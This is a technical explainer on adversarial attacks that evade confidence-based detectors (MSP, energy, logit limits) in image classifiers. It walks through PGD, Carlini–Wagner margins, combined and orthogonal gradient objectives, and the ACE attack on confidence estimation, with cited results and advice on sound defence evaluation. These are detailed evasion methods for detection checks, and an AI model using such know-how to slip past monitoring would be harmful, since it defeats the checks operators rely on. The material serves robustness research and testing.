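# Attacks that manipulate prediction scores to evade confidence-based detectors, and statistical defences against them

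## What is a confidence-based detector, and what can its attacker do?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and with every prediction they output numbers that people read as the confidence of that prediction. A confidence-based detector computes a score from those numbers, and if the score crosses a threshold, the system rejects the input or hands it to a person. Much of the detector's appeal is that it needs no second model and almost no extra computation.

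Companies use such rules in practice. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that forwards uncertain inputs to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector, using simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Analysts would never have received a page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, so nobody can infer from this count how many attempts succeeded.

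Most research on attacking these rules uses image classifiers, and its results need not carry over to text, audio or network traffic.

### Scores computed from the output

A network that distinguishes K classes ends in K real numbers, z₁ to z_K, one per class. These are the logits, and the prediction is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people treat as class probabilities:

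pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Four common confidence scores follow from these quantities.

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, maxᵢ pᵢ.
- The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest.
- The entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all of it and log K when every class has an equal share, so a low entropy means high confidence.
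- The energy score, log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), is the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the last of these for detection. The paper defines the energy with a minus sign and compares the negative energy with the threshold. The two minus signs cancel, which gives the formula above, so a higher score means a more normal input.

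If a three-class classifier gives an input the logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.3. The MSP is 54.6/58.3 = 0.936 and the energy is log 58.3 = 4.07. The table gives both scores for three other inputs.

| Logits | MSP | Margin | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 3 | 0.27 | 4.07 |
| (9, 6, 5) | 0.936 | 3 | 0.27 | 9.07 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.68 |
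| (7, 6.5, 6) | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 7.68 |

Adding 5 to each of the logits (4, 1, 0) gives (9, 6, 5). This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so MSP, margin and entropy do not change. The energy, however, rises by 5. MSP and energy can therefore rank inputs in opposite orders. By energy, the low-confidence input with logits (7, 6.5, 6) looks more normal than the high-confidence input with logits (4, 1, 0).

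The two scores are related by log MSP = (largest logit) − (energy). In the first row that is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, which gives an MSP of about 0.936 if the energy is not rounded first. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction discards useful information, because familiar inputs tend to have both a larger top logit and a higher energy. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) gave a CIFAR-10 test image an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of 11.19, and gave a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of 7.11.

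Rounding also hides any further growth in the top logit once the MSP has reached 1 to within the computer's precision. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered an image until a standard network labelled it "radio", and then continued altering it. Versions with top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000 all had a confidence of 1. The largest logit that network produced for any natural image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, so checking the raw logits would have exposed all three versions. However, they placed no limit on how far the image could change, and an attacker does not need to raise the logit that far.

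### Setting a threshold and measuring the result

To set a threshold, a defender collects, say, 1,000 normal inputs that were not used in training, then computes and sorts their scores. If the threshold τ is just above the 50th lowest score, the rule "flag x if s(x) < τ" flags 5% of this sample and should flag about 5% of future normal inputs. That share is the false-positive rate (FPR). The defender needs no attacked inputs, which is convenient because nobody knows what the next attack will look like, but the threshold therefore contains no information about attacks.

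The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that the rule flags. It means little without the false-positive rate (FPR). If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 90 attacks and 495 harmless inputs. Papers on attacks therefore often report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 5%, as *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) does.

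A third measure, the AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as τ varies over its full range, and it equals the probability that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, attacked inputs tend to score as less suspicious than normal ones.

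The AUROC averages over thresholds that no one would ever use, and it can disagree with the TPR at a sensible FPR. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of house numbers, MSP had the slightly better AUROC (0.919 against 0.910 for energy). Yet with the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, MSP missed 48% of the house numbers and energy missed 36%. (Papers in this area often count normal inputs as the "positives". The "FPR at 95% TPR" that Liu and colleagues report is this miss rate.)

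An attacker wants an input to both fool the classifier and get past the detector, so a low true positive rate (TPR) doesn't help if the classifier still labels the attacker's inputs correctly. The joint success rate is the share of all inputs that are misclassified and accepted. If an attack on 1,000 images changes 900 predictions and the detector flags 810 of those 900, the joint success rate is 9%.

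### The regularity behind the method

The use of MSP as a detector dates to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which compared the MSPs of classifiers' correct and incorrect predictions on test inputs. Incorrect predictions tended to have lower MSPs. The AUROC for telling them from correct ones was 0.97 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. MSPs also tended to be lower for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the classifier was trained on. The CIFAR-10 classifier's MSPs separated photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 0.95.

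The value of the MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%, and random noise given to the digit classifier averaged 91%. Detection still worked because normal inputs scored even higher, and a threshold depends only on how the scores rank. How well the MSP separates normal inputs from others depends on the data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but weblogs with only 0.61, because weblogs resemble newspapers more closely.

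*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat, and this still seems right for spotting ordinary errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared scores on 16 combinations of network and image dataset. The average AUROC was 0.876 for MSP, 0.874 for the logit margin, 0.870 for the negative entropy and 0.784 for energy. They attribute energy's lower result to the uncalibrated scale of the logits in networks where only the last layer had been retrained. Energy has an advantage on unfamiliar inputs, but it is not the better score for every task.

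All of this applies to data that no attacker has altered. The softmax formula does not tie wrong answers to low probabilities. Training on natural images produces that link for natural images, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that preserve it. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim otherwise, and left the detection of deliberately altered inputs to separate work.

### Altering the input

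An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines it as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but has a different predicted class. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which class x′ should get.

"Close" needs a number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in some norm. Two norms cover most of the literature:

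- the L∞ norm, maxₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the L2 norm, √(Σₖ (x′ₖ − xₖ)²), is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images.

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing every value by the full amount moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74 when values are scaled from 0 to 1.

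Real attackers obey no such limit, as the phishing pages show. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these budgets give a highly limited picture of real threats. They defend the budgets because they make robustness measurable, and because a system that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, passing a small-budget test doesn't show that a system would withstand a real attacker.

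The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss on input x with true class y, usually −log p_y, which grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. For an L∞ budget, each step of PGD is

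xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead changes the pixels to lower the loss on the chosen class.

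PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they studied only the classifier's loss, and an attacker facing a detector must also evade the detector. Some defences also spoil the gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which Carlini and colleagues discuss as gradient masking. A failed PGD run is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works than a successful run is that the defence can be broken.

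Plain PGD is enough to invert the MSP detector, so that attacked images usually get higher confidence scores than clean ones. Kalita and Singh ran ten steps of PGD against 14 CIFAR-10 networks, without trying to evade any detector, and measured how well MSP separated clean images from attacked ones. On unfamiliar but unattacked images, the AUROC was 0.890 (house numbers) and 0.853 (CIFAR-100). Under attack, it was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. Energy did no better, at 0.366, 0.106 and 0.022 for the same budgets.

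PGD keeps increasing the loss after the prediction flips, which drives the true class's probability towards zero. That probability moves to a wrong class, so the MSP climbs towards 1. As a result, at the largest budget, an attacked image scored as more suspicious than a clean one in only about 2 of 100 random pairs.

A defender could respond by flagging suspiciously high scores, but the attacker can also control how high the score goes. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a parameter, κ, that lets the attacker choose how far the target class's logit should exceed the next largest (the logit margin). An attacker who knows the detector can also include its score in the loss, so that a single search looks for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector.

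### What the attacker knows

The danger depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier, as in Kalita and Singh's experiment. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters, and tries to evade the classifier and the detector at once. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has to build a substitute, attack that, and hope the result transfers to the real detector. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector to evade it.

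Other attackers can only send queries, and recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the system returns its confidence scores or logits, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the label. The difference matters for a confidence-based detector because a service that returns its scores gives the attacker the number that the detector compares with its threshold.

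Researchers nonetheless make it their standard assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which is called the "white-box" setting. The argument comes from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. Hosseini and colleagues quote Claude Shannon's version, "The enemy knows the system". A design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it has leaked. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender small secrets if they are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. For example, the defender can add fresh random noise to each input, as long as the attacker knows the noise's distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't meet these conditions, because an attacker can calculate it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

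There is also a practical reason to test against a fully informed attacker. A defence that survives one will survive a less informed attacker, but the reverse does not follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar point, that full access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of robustness. Most real attackers have nothing like full access, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, so a white-box break should not be read as a forecast of what will happen to a particular deployed system. Defences should still be tested against informed attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum for a credible test, in which the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Carlini and colleagues regard success against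 an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that does not suggest the defence will withstand further attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. PGD and related attacks, which NIST calls evasion attacks, change only the input to a trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, which shapes the scores before the defender measures them. A backdoor attack requires both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later activates it with a chosen trigger in the input. Scores on normal data without the trigger may look ordinary, in which case a threshold set on that data will not reveal the backdoor.

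## How does an attacker fool the classifier and the detector at once?

An attacker who only needs a wrong prediction can stop as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the largest logit. Tied classes can each have a probability of at most 0.5, so the MSP just past the boundary is about 0.5 at most. In many tasks normal images score well above that, so a threshold on the MSP catches the attack. But an attacker who continues past the boundary, as plain PGD does, soon raises the MSP above the threshold.

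### Choosing how far to go past the boundary

The parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack sets the stopping point. In the version that Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) used in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ), where ℓ(x′) = max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ }

Here t is the target class and c is a positive weight. The difference inside ℓ measures how far the target's logit trails the highest other logit. It is positive until the image crosses the boundary, then grows more negative as the target's lead increases. Once the lead reaches κ, ℓ stays at −κ, and the attacker can improve the result only by making δ smaller. The search therefore ends just past the boundary when κ = 0, and at a lead of 5 when κ = 5.

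This also fixes a minimum for the MSP. If one of K logits leads all the others by at least κ, then

MSP ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−κ))

With ten classes, a lead of 4.4 between the top logit and the next guarantees a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.9. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a lead of 9.2 is enough for the same guarantee. If a defender raises the MSP threshold, the attacker can therefore respond by raising κ, the minimum lead the attack aims for, which requires a somewhat larger change to the image.

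### Flagging abnormally large logits

An attacker who pushes an image too far past the decision boundary makes it detectable in another way, because the top logit keeps growing after the confidence has reached 100%. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore proposed flagging any image whose top logit is larger than those of normal images.

To set the limit for a class, they took the top logits of its correctly classified training images and found the quartiles. A quarter of the values lie below Q₁ and a quarter lie above Q₃. The limit is

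T = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

If Q₁ is 12, Q₃ is 16 and k is 3, the limit is 28. A few extreme values hardly move the quartiles. The rule also does not assume that logits follow any particular distribution, which is useful because their distributions differ a lot between classes and between networks. On five combinations of dataset and network, the rule flagged 0.1% to 1.7% of normal images with k = 1.5, and at most 0.07% with k = 3. Ozbulak and colleagues then chose k for each network so that the rule flagged no normal images. They chose it using the test images, so the zero does not predict the false-positive rate on new images.

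They also estimated how much of the logit range the rule closes to an attacker. For each class, they found the highest logit their attacks could reach and calculated what share of the range from zero to that logit lies above the limit. The averages were 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% for three ImageNet networks. These are shares of the logit range, not detection rates, although the paper presents them as approximate shares of adversarial examples detected. If an attack can reach a logit of 100 and the limit is 25, the rule covers 75% of the range but never flags an attacker who stops at 24.

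Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to assume that an attacker knows both the model and the defence, but they concede that such an attacker can easily bypass their rule by adding a constraint that keeps the logits below the limits. They recommend the rule only as a first check that takes little computation, before a more complex defence.

A detector that combines a lower limit on the MSP with an upper limit on the logits can still be fooled, because it has to accept the band of scores between them, where normal images lie. Standard attacks tend to miss this band. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, observe that attacks which minimise the change to an image end abnormally close to the decision boundary, while PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence. A detector that catches both may therefore look strong even though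 an adaptive attacker can aim for the band between them.

### Forcing a typical softmax distribution

Aiming for the band might still make the attack harder. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They summarised each softmax output by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution. This equals log K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes, so it is large for confident predictions. They computed the standard deviation σ of this divergence over correctly classified test images, then searched for adversarial images whose divergence stayed within a chosen distance of the normal mean. To enforce this limit, they added a penalty that grows without bound as the divergence approaches either edge of the allowed interval. An attempt failed if it produced no adversarial image within 1,000 steps.

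| Allowed distance from the mean | L2 change | Largest pixel change | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| σ | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| σ/2 | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| σ/4 | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

The constraint made the L2 change 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, and up to 37% of attempts failed. These numbers do not rise steadily as the interval narrows, which suggests that they partly reflect how well the search happened to work. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an adversarial image must lose quality to get a typical softmax distribution, but they said that attackers could already bypass the detector.

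Later attacks give little support to the claim about quality. Even without the constraint, the largest pixel change in the table is 0.081, or about 21/255. Tramèr and colleagues stayed within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and evaded a logit-based detector every time by giving attacked images logits like those of normal images from another class. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a better search produced typical logits with less than a third of the pixel change that Hendrycks and Gimpel's constrained search used.

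One possible reason is that their penalty restricted every step of the search, not just the final result. To change class, the output has to pass through a tie between two classes. With ten classes, the KL divergence at a tie is at most log 5, or 1.61, while that of a fully confident prediction is log 10, or 2.30. If the allowed interval lies above 1.61, an image changed in small steps incurs the penalty before it reaches the class boundary.

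### One objective for both goals

The parameter κ is enough against MSP, which depends only on differences between logits, but not against the energy score. Suppose an attacker changes an image's logits from (9, 6, 5) to (2, 7, 1). The second class now leads by 5 and the MSP has risen from 0.936 to 0.991, but the energy has fallen from 9.07 to 7.01. The altered image passes an MSP detector more easily than the original did, but may fail an energy detector.

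An attacker who wants a method for any detector can put the detector's score into the objective. Let S(x′) be that score, with its sign chosen so that higher means more suspicious, and let L(x′, y) be the classifier's loss on the true class y. The attacker then maximises

J(x′) = L(x′, y) − λ · S(x′)

within the perturbation budget. The weight λ sets how much evasion counts relative to misclassification. The search is PGD with a different gradient:

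1. Compute ∇L, the direction that makes the true class less likely.
2. Compute ∇S, the direction that makes the input more suspicious, through every component of the detector.
3. Take a step along ∇L − λ∇S.
4. Pull the image back inside the budget and repeat.
5. After the last step, check that the prediction is wrong and that S is below the detector's threshold.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary PGD. A large λ can stop the attack from ever starting, because the starting image is normal and already evades the detector without any changes.

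A classifier with two classes and an MSP detector shows how this happens. Let p be the probability of the true class, let the loss be −log p and let S be −log MSP. As long as the prediction is correct, the MSP is p itself, and the objective becomes

J = −log p + λ log p = −(1 − λ) log p

The two terms of J conflict only before the search reaches the boundary. There, if λ is below 1, J grows as p falls, so the search moves towards the boundary. If λ is above 1, J grows as p rises, and the search makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer. Past the boundary the MSP is 1 − p, so both terms grow as p falls, whatever the value of λ.

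Suppose that p starts at 0.95 and λ is 2. The objective is then −0.05 at the start, −0.69 at the boundary and 2.89 at p = 0.05, where the prediction is wrong and confident. The successful attack has the highest value, but the objective falls between the start and the boundary, so an attacker who follows the gradient from the start moves away from that solution.

### A worked example with three signals

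Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that an attacker who can game any single measure would find it harder to game several at once. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, built a detector of this type for classifiers that are already trained. It combines three signals:

- the energy score, computed after subtracting the average logits of normal images;
- an estimate of how small a change in the network's late features would erase the top class's lead;
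- the amount by which the predicted probabilities change when the detector mirrors or crops the image.

The detector rescales each signal using normal images. It then gives the most weight to whichever signal is most abnormal for the image being checked.

Gursoy and Mansard tested it against an attacker who knew the detector and all its settings. They ran 40 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images for each of four networks. Before combining the two gradients, they scaled each to length 1, so that only λ determined their relative weight. The table gives the joint success rate in per cent at an FPR of 5%. The last column gives the share of the 2,000 images that each network misclassified before any attack, calculated from the number it classified correctly.

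| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | No attack: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 19.0 |

On ResNet-50, ordinary PGD succeeds on 77.0% of images, and adding a small weight on evasion raises this to 96.0%. Increasing the weight to λ = 2 lowers the rate to 26.2%, just above the 24.4% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. At λ = 4, the joint success rate on all four networks is within three percentage points of the natural error rate. The attack then changes almost no predictions, and most of the remaining successes are images that the classifier already got wrong and the detector did not flag.

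The drop between λ = 1 and λ = 2 fits the two-class calculation. When two gradients of equal length point in exactly opposite directions, evasion outweighs misclassification as soon as λ exceeds 1. When they oppose each other only partly, it takes a larger λ. (Each PGD step uses only the signs of the combined gradient, so this is an approximation.)

The table also shows that an attack that ignores the detector (λ = 0) can be misleading about which networks are safest. Under that attack, Swin-T looks like the safest of the four networks and ResNet-50 the least safe. At the most effective λ for each network, Swin-T is the least safe, with a joint success rate of 99.3%, and ViT-B/16 is the safest, at 86.5%. The most effective attack made every network misclassify at least 99.7% of the images it had originally classified correctly, so nearly all the attack's failures on ViT-B/16 were images that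 the detector flagged.

Combining three signals did not stop this attacker. The images made to evade TriScore also evaded several simpler detectors, including MSP and energy, at least 99% of the time, although the attacker had not targeted them. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claims to attacks that ignore the detector. Their attack used no restarts, so a more persistent attacker might do better. These results cover one detector on four networks and do not prove that every combination of signals must fail.

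### Attacking without a fixed weight

An attacker can choose the weight λ by trying several values and keeping any image that succeeds. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that this may not be enough. A neural network's loss surface is not convex, so a value that suits the end of the search may be wrong at the start, and in the worst case no single value works throughout. They call the typical failure "perturbation waste", in which the attacker uses up the perturbation budget pushing the detector's score far below its threshold while the classifier is still right, or pushing the classifier far into error while the detector still flags the image.

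Their simplest remedy is selective gradient descent. At each step, the attacker checks whether the classifier predicts the target class. If it does not, the step improves only the classifier loss. If it does, the step lowers only the detector's score, even if the image already passes the detector. Because each step uses only one of the two objectives, the attacker does not have to choose a weight to balance them.

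The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and then each step undoes the one before it. Orthogonal PGD addresses this by removing the part of a step that affects the other goal. When the attacker is working on the classifier, the step uses

∇L − [ (∇L · ∇S) / (∇S · ∇S) ] ∇S

in place of ∇L, where L is now the loss on the target class, which the attacker lowers. When the attacker is working on the detector, the two gradients swap roles.

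Suppose an image has two pixels, the classifier loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), and the detector's score falls fastest in the direction (0, −1). Raising the second pixel would lower the classifier loss but raise the detector's score. The formula removes this conflicting part and leaves (3, 0). A small step in that direction lowers the classifier loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. A larger step can still change the score because the gradients change along the way, so the attacker recomputes them after each step.

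Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken before:

- Honeypot, whose designers plant patterns in training that attacks tend to reproduce, and flag inputs whose internal activations resemble those patterns;
- Dense Layer Analysis, a second network that reads the classifier's internal activations;
- the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which compares the predictions of two related classifiers;
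- SPAM, which measures statistical dependence between neighbouring pixels.

None of these detectors just thresholds a confidence score, so the results show how widely the attack applies rather than how weak MSP is. The first three tests used CIFAR-10, and the SPAM test used ImageNet. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that made the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class and also evaded the detector, at an FPR of 5%. Perturbation budgets are in the L∞ norm, and 0.031 is 8/255 rounded.

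| Detector | Success in the original tests | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

Forcing a particular wrong class is harder than causing just any error, so an untargeted attacker could succeed more often than these numbers show. At the larger budget, the orthogonal attack still had success rates of 62% to 98% when the FPR was raised to 50%, which no real system could tolerate. The Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis teams confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors. The SPAM result is slightly less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues kept the pixel statistics but replaced the classifier applied to them with a small neural network.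 They could not compute useful gradients through the original classifier.

Dense Layer Analysis is the exception at the smaller budget. The simpler selective attack did more than twice as well against it as the orthogonal one. This may be because the orthogonal formula removes any part that the two gradients share, including the part that would have helped both goals. The attacker therefore still has choices to make without λ, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences. The same row supports a weaker version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim. A detector can make an attack harder when the budget is very tight, but at the usual 8/255 this advantage was gone.

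### What makes a test of a detector weak

The most common weakness in evaluations of these defences is attacking only the classifier. Against Honeypot, Bryniarski and colleagues first ran a single-step attack, related to PGD, that ignored the detector. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector caught it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Their adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against the same detector. An attack that ignores the detector tests only whether the detector recognises the patterns that attack produces, which a different attack may not produce.

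Adding the detector to the objective with one fixed λ is not much better. A tester who tried only λ = 2 against TriScore would report a joint success rate of 26.2% on ResNet-50 and might call the detector robust. Even λ = 1 gives 70.7%, still below the 77.0% for plain PGD. An adaptive attack that does worse than a non-adaptive one suggests a flaw in the attack. In a sound test, the tester tries many weights, including zero, and reports the best result, with separate rates for misclassification and evasion so that readers can tell which one the attacker failed to achieve.

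Some defences contain rounding, sorting or other operations that pass no useful gradient, so PGD fails because it has no direction to follow. The usual solution is to run the real operation when computing the output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues did this for the rounding of pixel differences in SPAM. TriScore's second signal already contains a gradient, so Gursoy and Mansard used a similar shortcut. They recomputed that gradient's size at each step but treated it as a constant when differentiating. If a defence uses random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

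Tramèr and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier defence called k-Winners-Take-All. It keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input make the logits jump. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, and found adversarial examples only by chance. When they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, accuracy fell to 0.16%. They broke another defence by removing a step that computed log(exp(y)), which in theory changes nothing but in practice made the gradients unstable.

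Attacks can also fail because the tester stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the original k-Winners-Take-All tests for using only 20 to 40 attack steps, and note that repeating an attack from new starting points can often cut accuracy by another ten percentage points or more. An attacker can even fool a randomised defence by sending the same input again. One classifier they examined misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time through its randomness alone. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who submits the image 45 times has a 90% chance of causing at least one error.

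A test can also use a good attack but report the wrong metric. Against ten attacks that weren't designed to evade it, TriScore had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the network, and beat all 15 detectors that Gursoy and Mansard compared it with. But at an FPR of 5%, it flagged only 6.4% to 13.2% of the attacked images, while flagging images at random would have caught 5%. These ten attacks are a mixed group, and TriScore did much better against some others, such as the PGD run on Swin-T at λ = 0. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the images that escaped the detector fooled the classifier, which is what the attacker needs. The joint success rate at a realistic FPR measures this directly. It includes the classifier's ordinary errors, so a report should also give the error rate without an attack, or count only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

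Testing of defences has improved, but not enough. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *Obfuscated Gradients*, which examined the 2018 group, found the original evaluations inadequate even under the defenders' own limits on the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers, and circumvented every one. They chose the thirteen to cover different ideas, not at random, but did not select them by outcome. A 2025 study of twelve defences for language models also found that most failed against adaptive attackers.

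The thirteen attacks needed no new techniques, and each was simpler than the adaptive attack that the defence's designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and added complexity only when that failed, since it is easier to see why a simple attack isn't working. They also checked whether the attack's objective measured success, because some designers had used objectives that could be fully optimised without producing a successful attack. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate this kind of testing.

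## Can an attacker change the confidence without changing the prediction?

An attacker can also change a model's confidence while leaving every prediction as it is. This harms any system that treats confident and unconfident predictions differently, such as a lender that grants a loan only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which does this. ACE makes correct predictions less confident by moving their inputs towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and makes wrong predictions more confident by moving their inputs away from it. Accuracy does not change, so a defender who monitors only accuracy will not detect the attack.

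Suppose a two-class classifier makes four predictions, and a detector rejects any prediction with an MSP below 0.70.

| Prediction | MSP before | Decision before | MSP after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.95 | accept | 0.65 | reject |
| B, correct | 0.85 | accept | 0.62 | reject |
| C, correct | 0.75 | accept | 0.55 | reject |
| D, wrong | 0.65 | reject | 0.95 | accept |

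The predicted class keeps a probability above 0.5 in every row, so no label changes and accuracy stays at 75%. Before the attack, the detector accepts the three correct predictions and rejects the incorrect one, but after the attack it accepts only the incorrect one.

ACE needs a single gradient, unlike the repeated steps of PGD:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the image, and keep only its signs.
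2. Change every pixel by ε, in the direction that lowers this probability if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong.
3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, leave the image unaltered.

The attacker has to know which predictions are correct, which may be hard to find out. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a substitute for the true labels. The attacker could also ignore the true labels and raise the confidence of one label everywhere, such as "approve" at the lender.

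ACE creates no new errors, so its joint success rate can't exceed the classifier's ordinary error rate. That makes it a weaker threat than an attack that also causes misclassification, but it needs much smaller changes to the image because the image never has to reach the classifier's decision boundary.

### Damage to the ranking

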